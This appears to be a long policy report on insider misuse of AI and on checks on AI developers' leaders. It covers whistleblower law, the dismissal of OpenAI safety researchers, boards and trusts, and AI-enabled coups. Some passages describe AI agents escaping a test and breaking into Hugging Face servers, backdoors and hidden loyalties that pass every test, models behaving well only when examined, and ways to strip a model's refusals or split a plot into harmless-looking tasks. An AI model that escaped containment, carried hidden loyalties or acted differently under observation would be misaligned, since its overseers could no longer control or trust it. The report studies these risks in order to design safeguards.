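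An AI developer could record breaches such as borrowing a login, turning off a log to save time or using an internal model to look up an acquaintance. Suppose 4,900 ordinary staff each attract an average of 0.05 concerns a year that have innocent explanations. If these arise independently, the chance that a given person collects three or more in a year is about 1 in 50,000, so such a pattern would deserve attention. But if 100 safety testers, whose work looks alarming to outsiders, attract an average of one each, about eight of them would reach three in a year by chance. As with automated alarms, whoever reads the records therefore has to compare people with others who do the same job.

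### How often tips expose fraud

The best figures on how organisations catch insiders come from research on fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds by people against their own employers. The 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories. Tips first exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent for internal audit and 13 per cent for management review. Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees, and many of the rest came from customers and suppliers.

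These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered and a fraud examiner then investigated. They leave out undetected frauds, which may be numerous, and any frauds that audits deterred. The figures show that organisations with auditors still learn about many frauds from people who report them, but they do not show that a tip line is three times as good as an audit.

Tips about AI misuse may be less common, because its victims are less likely than an unpaid supplier or an overcharged customer to know they have something to report. Still, one of the police officers who tracked a former girlfriend was discovered through a colleague, and Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using its models without permission.

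### Where an AI employee could take a concern

Team-mates are usually best placed to notice misuse, because they know what a person is supposed to be working on. Engineers who maintain the logs may see odd patterns, and contractors see each other's work when the developer's own staff do not. A deployer's staff may notice that a colleague knows something about a neighbour that only a police or hospital database contains.

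Employees who suspect misuse could report it to a manager, the security team, a hotline or the board, or outside the company to a regulator, an evaluator or the press. The law protects only some of these reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive cover different people and different dangers. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would add a third set of rules.

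| Law | People it covers | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |
| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including data protection and, from August 2026, the AI Act | Internal channels and public authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |
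| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses and serious dangers | Managers, regulators and Congress |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform directors every quarter. In the EU, employers with at least 50 workers must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. These deadlines address the failure in the Nassar case, where reports disappeared after someone had received them.

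California's SB 53 is narrow. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not protect an engineer who reports a colleague for tracking a former partner, though an older Californian law protects employees who report suspected crimes to a manager or the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors, which is a serious omission when tens of thousands of them may have access to a developer's models. In the EU, the directive would probably protect the same engineer, because tracking someone this way is likely to breach data protection law.

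Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors and stop companies from using employment agreements to waive its protections. It was still in committee at the end of that year.

AI developers have been slow to publish their own policies on reporting concerns. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection if they spoke about risks. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI had already promised to stop enforcing agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. In October 2024 it published a policy that offers staff an anonymous hotline and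 confirms their right to go to government agencies. That month's version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and protection from retaliation.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's policy had been public for two years when the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. The dismissals followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

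On 1 September *The Information* published an article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI, and found that some messages had been set to disappear. It dismissed them on 1 October.

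OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not give details.

The researchers deny leaking to *The Information* or sharing confidential information outside the company. Each gave a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but would not put this in writing. Balesni blamed contact with outside safety organisations and said the three had put safety ahead of the company's interests. In their joint letter of 8 October, they wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

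Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She had access to it for recruiting and, by her account, had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. If that is right, OpenAI failed to apply least privilege and then blamed her for the result. The company would still have a legitimate complaint if she read the messages after the recruiting work ended.

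Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. The three explanations do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI may have had a different complaint about each person. Disappearing messages are common among people who value privacy, but they also destroy the record that could show whether a leak took place. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff, but that does not explain why, by Korbak's account, it would not give him its reasons in writing.

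Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that, according to their letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, staff noticed the danger and told the right people, but the executives failed to act on the warning.

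SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers' conversations with outsiders, even about a catastrophic danger, because METR and Greenblatt are not public authorities, managers or colleagues. The law therefore gives employees no protected right to speak to the people most likely to understand a technical warning.

### Secrecy and the right to warn

A rule against insiders mishandling information can also silence people who report danger. One reason for strict confidentiality is that a company cannot recall a secret once it is out. Spies are also a real threat. Free Press Journal mentions that an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room was arrested shortly before the dismissals. An honest researcher may misjudge which details would help a rival or a foreign government, and a friend outside the company may have a phone that is easy to hack. A company also cannot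 make an exception for good motives, because a spy would claim to have them too.

The case for protected disclosure is that a company with complete control over information also controls the evidence against itself. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Staff may be the only people who know that an official account is wrong. They also have to guess what they are allowed to disclose, and if the company dismisses people without a clear explanation, they will disclose much less than that. This could happen even if OpenAI's firings in October were entirely justified.

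Earlier disputes at OpenAI make that fear easier to understand. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said that human resources had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security against espionage, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. This is only his account, but punishing a warning to the board would be hard to defend on grounds of confidentiality, because such a warning puts no secret at risk.

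Secrecy also makes warnings harder to assess. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories of the 2024 letter gave few details. Readers had no way to know whether the signatories had little to tell or their agreements stopped them from saying more.

The signatories proposed a compromise. Staff would take concerns anonymously to the board, a regulator or a suitable independent organisation, and would go public only if such a process did not exist or had failed. Companies could still protect their trade secrets. American law already does something similar on a small scale, by giving immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

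US intelligence agencies, which like AI companies guard dangerous secrets, have had a formal process for reporting urgent concerns since 1998. An employee can take a concern to an inspector general, who assesses it and passes it to the head of the agency, who must send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The agency head can still delay a complaint, as the acting director of national intelligence did in 2019 with one about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. A safer design would let the inspector general send a copy directly to Congress.

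A developer could approve a few outside evaluators in advance, bind them to secrecy and give staff a recorded channel for talking to them. A researcher worried about a fault in a safety monitor could then describe it in full without using a private phone. Sending the same details to a friend would still break the rules, whatever the motive. If the company wanted to dismiss someone who had recently raised a concern, a person outside management would first examine the evidence and give the employee written reasons. This would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could suspend the employee's access in the meantime, so the delay need not put secrets at risk.

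The arrangement depends on evaluators being independent enough to offend the developer. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission for its next investigation may hesitate to press a complaint, so employees would still need a protected way to report to a public authority.

### Applying the transfer conditions to reporting

The access condition depends on whether anyone who could report is close enough to see the misuse. In a school, children and other adults are usually nearby, but an employee alone with a model may have no witness unless colleagues can see the requests or the employee talks about them. The reporting channel also has to be open to contractors and their vendors' staff, who may be the only witnesses on platforms that the developer's employees rarely use.

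Colleagues recognise misuse more easily when the rules are specific. "Do not use internal models to look up people you know" gives a witness something definite to report, while "use models responsibly" does not. Anyone who receives a concern about a tester also needs to know the tester's current assignment.

Reporting systems fail to meet the requirement of independence more often than any other. Reports should go to at least two people who neither manage the suspect nor depend on the suspect's work. For a small deployer, one of them may have to be outside the organisation.

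Reporting is also slow. The typical fraud in the ACFE's 2024 data lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A tip will rarely arrive in time to stop an AI tool from giving a single dangerous answer, but a colleague who notices an unexplained order for laboratory supplies and knows whom to call could still interrupt what the insider does with it.

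## When the insider is in charge

The people who run screening, approvals, audits and internal reporting usually answer to the organisation's leaders, which weakens these controls when a leader is the one misusing the tools. A chief executive can order two engineers to approve a request, cut the audit team's budget or dismiss whoever handles complaints. If the executive founded the company, nobody may ever have screened them. In Creve Coeur, the police chief who allegedly tracked his ex-wife ran the department that was responsible for catching such misuse.

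### Abuse by religious leaders

In October 2019 the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse reported on St Benedict's, a Catholic school in west London run by the monks of Ealing Abbey. One monk, David Pearce, headed the junior school until 1993. Another, Laurence Soper, had taught at the school before serving as abbot from 1991 to 2000, with authority over both the monastery and the school. Courts convicted Pearce in 2009 and Soper in 2017 of abusing pupils. Some teachers had suspected Pearce but feared for their jobs if they said so. While Soper was in office, anyone who complained to the abbot about Pearce would have been complaining to another abuser.

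The next abbot let Pearce go on living in the monastery, under restrictions, after a civil court found in 2006 that he had abused a boy. Pearce then abused a teenager who had a weekend job there.

The inquiry found a similar pattern in the Church of England. Peter Ball, the Bishop of Gloucester, accepted a police caution in 1993 for an offence against a young man and resigned. Several other people had written to the office of George Carey, then Archbishop of Canterbury, with concerns about Ball, but the office passed only one of their letters to the police. Ball went to prison in 2015 after admitting he had abused a series of teenagers and young men. Carey had authority over the Church's response and believed in Ball, although he was not an abuser himself.

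The usual remedy is to move oversight outside the leader's control. In 2011 Lord Carlile, a lawyer whom Ealing Abbey had asked to review its school, recommended that the abbey give up control of it, and a separate trust took over the following year. In 2020 the inquiry recommended that safeguarding officers in the Church of England be able to take key decisions, including reporting a case to the authorities, without the local bishop's agreement. The Church has moved slowly. In February 2025 its governing synod backed a plan to transfer most national safeguarding staff to an outside body, but left local officers in place while it studied the idea further.

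Outsiders can also miss problems. School inspectors visited St Benedict's in November 2009, a month after a judge had sent Pearce to prison, and found little wrong with its child protection. They returned in 2010 after a former parent complained, and this time they found serious shortcomings. Nobody has measured how much outside oversight reduces abuse by leaders, but the cases show that oversight from inside is close to worthless when the leader is the abuser or the abuser's friend.

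### The argument about AI-enabled coups

An AI developer's chief executive has the same kind of double authority as an abbot, over the people who use the models and the people who check on them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that somebody in this position could eventually use AI to take over a country. The argument goes like this:

1. A small group that wanted to seize power has always needed many other people to cooperate.
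2. AI may become able to do those people's work.
3. Leaders could get AI that serves them personally.
4. A small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power without much human support, including in an established democracy.

History supports fairly well the premise that a coup needs other people's cooperation. When hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. But this cooperation can be quite passive. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued that soldiers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so a few plotters can succeed if they seem to have won already. AI would therefore matter most where people would otherwise refuse to go along with a coup.

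The second premise is a forecast. It requires AI that can replace enough soldiers, officials, hackers and engineers that the refusal of the rest doesn't matter.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which the third premise could come true. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him or her. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it passes every test, is deployed in an army or a ministry, and serves that person at a critical moment. Or a few people could keep a far better model to themselves and use it for cyberattacks, weapons design, strategy and persuasion until nobody could stop them.

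The most obvious objection is that developers compete. If several companies have models of about the same quality, none of them has exclusive access to anything decisive. Davidson and colleagues reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. Stix and colleagues give an example in which better algorithms normally make training three times as efficient each year, and automated research raises this to nine times. A year's worth of normal progress then takes six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. A company that started three months ahead of a rival still improving at the old rate would be 15 months ahead after a year. They add that this progress might need no new data centres, so outsiders would not see it coming. However, the example assumes that the rival keeps improving at the old rate, when it would presumably automate its own research a few months later. A government could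 also end the competition by merging the companies into one project.

Others doubt that AI will be capable enough for such a coup. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its best internal model could not yet replace its researchers, and it is harder to test whether AI can run a country than whether it can do research. This is a good reason to think that nobody could stage such a coup today, but it is weak grounds for delaying safeguards, because a leader who already had the necessary AI would have little reason to accept them.

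The objection about secrecy is stronger. Dozens of people work on training a large model, and any of them might notice a hidden loyalty and talk. Davidson and colleagues answer that fewer people will need to be involved as AI takes over the work. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, much as a disloyal model might behave well only when examined. The company sold such cars in the United States for about seven years, so quite a few people can keep a secret of this kind. But the deception began to come to light when researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads, without any help from the company.

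A hidden loyalty seems the most worrying of the three routes. It doesn't require a large lead over competitors, and customers would spread the model themselves.

### An executive and a few researchers

Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers getting exclusive, unrestricted use of their company's next model, perhaps because the company fears leaks. They may intend no harm at first, but over time they start using the model for their own ends. It helps them produce persuasive material, find people's psychological weak points and plan complicated schemes. In a normal corporate fraud the executive needs subordinates, who leave a paper trail, but here the model does their work. The scenario ends with a challenge to an elected government. Stix and colleagues draw on Davidson and colleagues for that part, so the two works do not support each other independently.

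The early steps are more plausible than the last one, and they would be a betrayal of trust even if nothing followed. The executive in the earlier example would not need an army to make a model steer customers towards companies in which he or she holds shares.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think that a sudden jump in capability could put executives under "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their own models. They distinguish three degrees of subversion. A model with a systematic political bias is fairly easy to detect, because testers can ask it about politics many times. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The most advanced kind would pursue its secret master's interests in every situation without a trigger, but they think models at the time of writing were not capable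 of this.

Researchers can already plant working backdoors in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic's researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes. They also cite an experiment in which a filtering model failed to pick out poisoned training data even when told exactly how the attack worked.

Executives face weaker controls than other staff because they can often override security measures, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne support this with the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, but these cases of concentrated power were picked because they ended badly, and none involved an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that junior engineers have more direct contact with the training process than executives do, and they consider foreign states the most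 likely attackers. The case for treating executives separately rests on the weaker controls they face, so it does not depend on executives being more dishonest than other people.

### Written rules

The simplest check is a published rule about what a developer's own people may use its models for. It might forbid training a model to favour a particular person or company, or using an unreleased model in a political campaign. Stix and colleagues propose such a policy, with access levels based on need. They would enforce it through a technical team that monitors internal use and a board that supervises decisions about that use.

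A written rule gives honest engineers something to cite when they refuse an order. It also defines misuse in advance. Otherwise, an executive can describe almost anything as company business. But someone other than the executive has to enforce the rule.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that the industry adopt controls that bind even chief executives, but its own rules show how hard this is. Under the version in force from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risks are acceptable, then inform the board. Staff who want to report a breach can choose between recipients. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach a board member, but the policy has no such requirement for a complaint about the chief executive. It does require the company to show its full risk reports to at least 200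 employees, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

### Models that refuse their makers

A developer can also train its models to refuse. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic wrote that Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Coups have been harder to carry out because some soldiers and officials would refuse an illegal order. The aim is for AI to be able to refuse too if it takes over their work.

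A model's refusals could be valuable against an executive who can only give it instructions. They are much weaker against one who controls the training, since training on a few examples can remove them and a helpful-only version never had them. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't cover some of its specialised models. An executive could also divide a plot into tasks that each look harmless, such as listing generals, summarising their finances and drafting a speech.

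A model that judges its makers' orders may misjudge a lawful one, so it should do no more than decline and say so. A model that secretly worked against the company would itself be a danger.

A model's refusals can bind executives only if an outside party confirms that the model running inside the company is the one that passed the tests. Banerjee and Aarne suggest checking a digital fingerprint of the weights at each stage of development. This would reveal whether someone had swapped in a different model, but not whether a loyalty was already in the model when the first fingerprint was taken.

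### Sharing access

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most powerful systems with several independent parties, so that nobody has a monopoly on them. Other companies, courts, legislatures and outside researchers could then use a comparable model to check what a leader was doing or defend themselves.

This conflicts with least privilege, which would keep a dangerous model in as few hands as possible. Both principles can hold if several institutions share access and each limits it among its own staff. Sharing a model among five organisations with 20 authorised users each would make a coup by any one organisation harder, while adding far fewer potential misusers than a general release. The blocking classifiers can also stay on, since a court trying to detect a hidden loyalty doesn't need help with viruses. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was a small step in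 this direction, but the company has kept its stronger Model 2 for internal use.

### Boards and trusts

A board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many of the staff also stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Those directors had explained themselves badly and may have been wrong, but the episode shows that the legal power to remove a leader gives a board little control if the staff and investors side with the leader.

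Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small independent body that elects part of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

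By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, as loops reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), but one of the four was vacant and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. Because of the vacancy, the trust's three directors could not outvote the other three, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

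The ownership structure in Anthropic's stock market filing that month changed the balance again. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the seven founders get 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside investors are therefore not much of a check on them. The trust still elects most of the directors, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes a limit on this power. For one of the trust's four seats, a committee of the board can reject the trust's choice of director, or its decision to remove one without alleging misconduct, and put the question to a vote of the employees. This may protect the company from an erratic trust, but what happened at OpenAI suggests that employees are unlikely to vote against a popular chief executive.

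Critics also suspect that the trust exists only as long as shareholders tolerate it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that shareholders can apparently overrule or change the trust, on terms the company has not published. The writer loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that any mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is secret. Until Anthropic publishes it, outsiders cannot tell how independent the trust is.

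The trust does have powers over safety decisions. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on other developers' models being just as risky, the trust and the board must both approve the risk report. Since 29 April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

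As of the August 2026 risk report, the trust had not requested a review. thezvi would have requested one, at the latest for the next report. The power to do so was only a few months old, and the trustees may have been satisfied with what they read. But the gap in the contractors' biological filters, disclosed in the August report, would have been a good occasion to use it. Otherwise, the company must get a full outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Automatic outside review would be better, because trustees who have to request a review must first show distrust of the people they work with.

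### What the law requires

Governments can restrain a leader whose board won't confront them. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same wording. The European Union has a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the most advanced models | Companies that have signed |
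| Internal use | Publish an approach to catastrophic risks from internal use, and report on these risks regularly | Tell the European AI Office how the company uses the model, including to build or test other models |
| Insiders | Describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised changes, by insiders as well as outsiders | Protect against insider threats and describe the security measures |
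| Standard to meet | The company's own published plan | Risks that the company can justify in detail as acceptable |

The American laws set no minimum standard for precautions. A developer must describe its precautions and then follow them, so a modest plan is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could deter a dishonest executive, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

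Both laws are also a poor fit for misuse by leaders. They cover how a company prevents unauthorised changes to its models, but a change that the chief executive orders may count as authorised. They also focus on catastrophes, so they do not cover an executive who quietly profits from a biased model. The EU Code explicitly mentions insider threats, but mainly in connection with security. The AI Act itself does not specify whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally.

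Much of the information stays confidential. Under SB 53, a company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of thing it removed and why. The company's regular summaries of internal risk go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex on insiders, which they acknowledge goes beyond what the law requires and what companies currently do.

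Some secrecy is reasonable, but it means that only the regulator can check whether a company's account of its defences is true. Delaney and colleagues warn that reports are only as valuable as the regulator's ability to assess them. A report that the chief executive has approved is unlikely to contain evidence against the chief executive, so inspectors would need to question staff in private and examine the logs themselves.

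### Overseers who want the power themselves

The case for government oversight depends on the government being the safer party. Davidson and colleagues do not assume that it is, since they think presidents and generals are among the people who might stage a coup. A government that can demand access to every developer's best model has more to misuse than any one company. An official who wanted that access could present the demand as a safety measure.

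Smaller overseers have the same problem. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors, so a faction that gained control of the trust could keep it and continue choosing most of Anthropic's directors. The limits on the trust look like weaknesses if the chief executive is the danger, but they look more sensible as a safeguard against the trustees.

One way to reduce the danger is to let overseers inspect and block AI systems but not use them. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs a few weeks to test a model on the developer's premises, but doesn't need a copy of it or the right to order changes. Oversight should also be divided among bodies that do not share a boss, such as a regulator, a legislative committee with members from rival parties, and a court. Logs of government use that officials cannot destroy would help keep the overseers honest. Dividing authority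 slows decisions, and an emergency may need one body that can order a model switched off. That power is fairly safe to give to a single official because nobody can take over a country by switching models off, although a ruler could use it selectively against opponents.

Davidson and colleagues think the best time to agree on such limits is before anyone knows who will benefit from breaking them. A company that expects to fall behind has good reason to want its rivals' leaders bound by rules, and so does a political party that expects to lose the next election.

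### Checks on leaders and the transfer conditions

Leaders can reach a model in more ways than other staff can, which makes the access condition harder to meet. They can use it themselves, tell somebody else to use it, or have it changed. A rule that covers only a leader's own account would miss the last two, so the log has to record who gave an instruction as well as who carried it out. The outside auditor also needs access to the helpful-only versions of the model and the training data.

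Staff can easily recognise some misuse by leaders, such as an order to an engineer to make a model recommend the chief executive's investments. But auditors cannot yet reliably find a hidden loyalty in a model if a skilled team has tried to conceal it. Until they can, it makes more sense to guard the training process, by having several people from different teams approve changes to it, than to rely on examining the finished model.

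Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Someone other than the leader must appoint and pay the overseer, and the leader must not be able to dismiss them. The Church of England's local safeguarding officers are still on the payroll of the dioceses whose bishops they may have to report. A developer's internal auditors are in the same position, and so is an outside evaluator who depends on the developer for the next contract. Few of the checks developers have set up so far would meet this condition.

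The time available to catch misuse depends on how it unfolds. The mission creep that Stix and colleagues describe might take months, which leaves time for an annual audit or a worried colleague to catch it. Quarterly reports would be too slow if automated research doubled the pace of progress, because each would then cover what used to be half a year of change. Once a leader controls AI that can overpower everybody else, no audit finding will matter, so checks on leaders have to be working before the company builds such a system.
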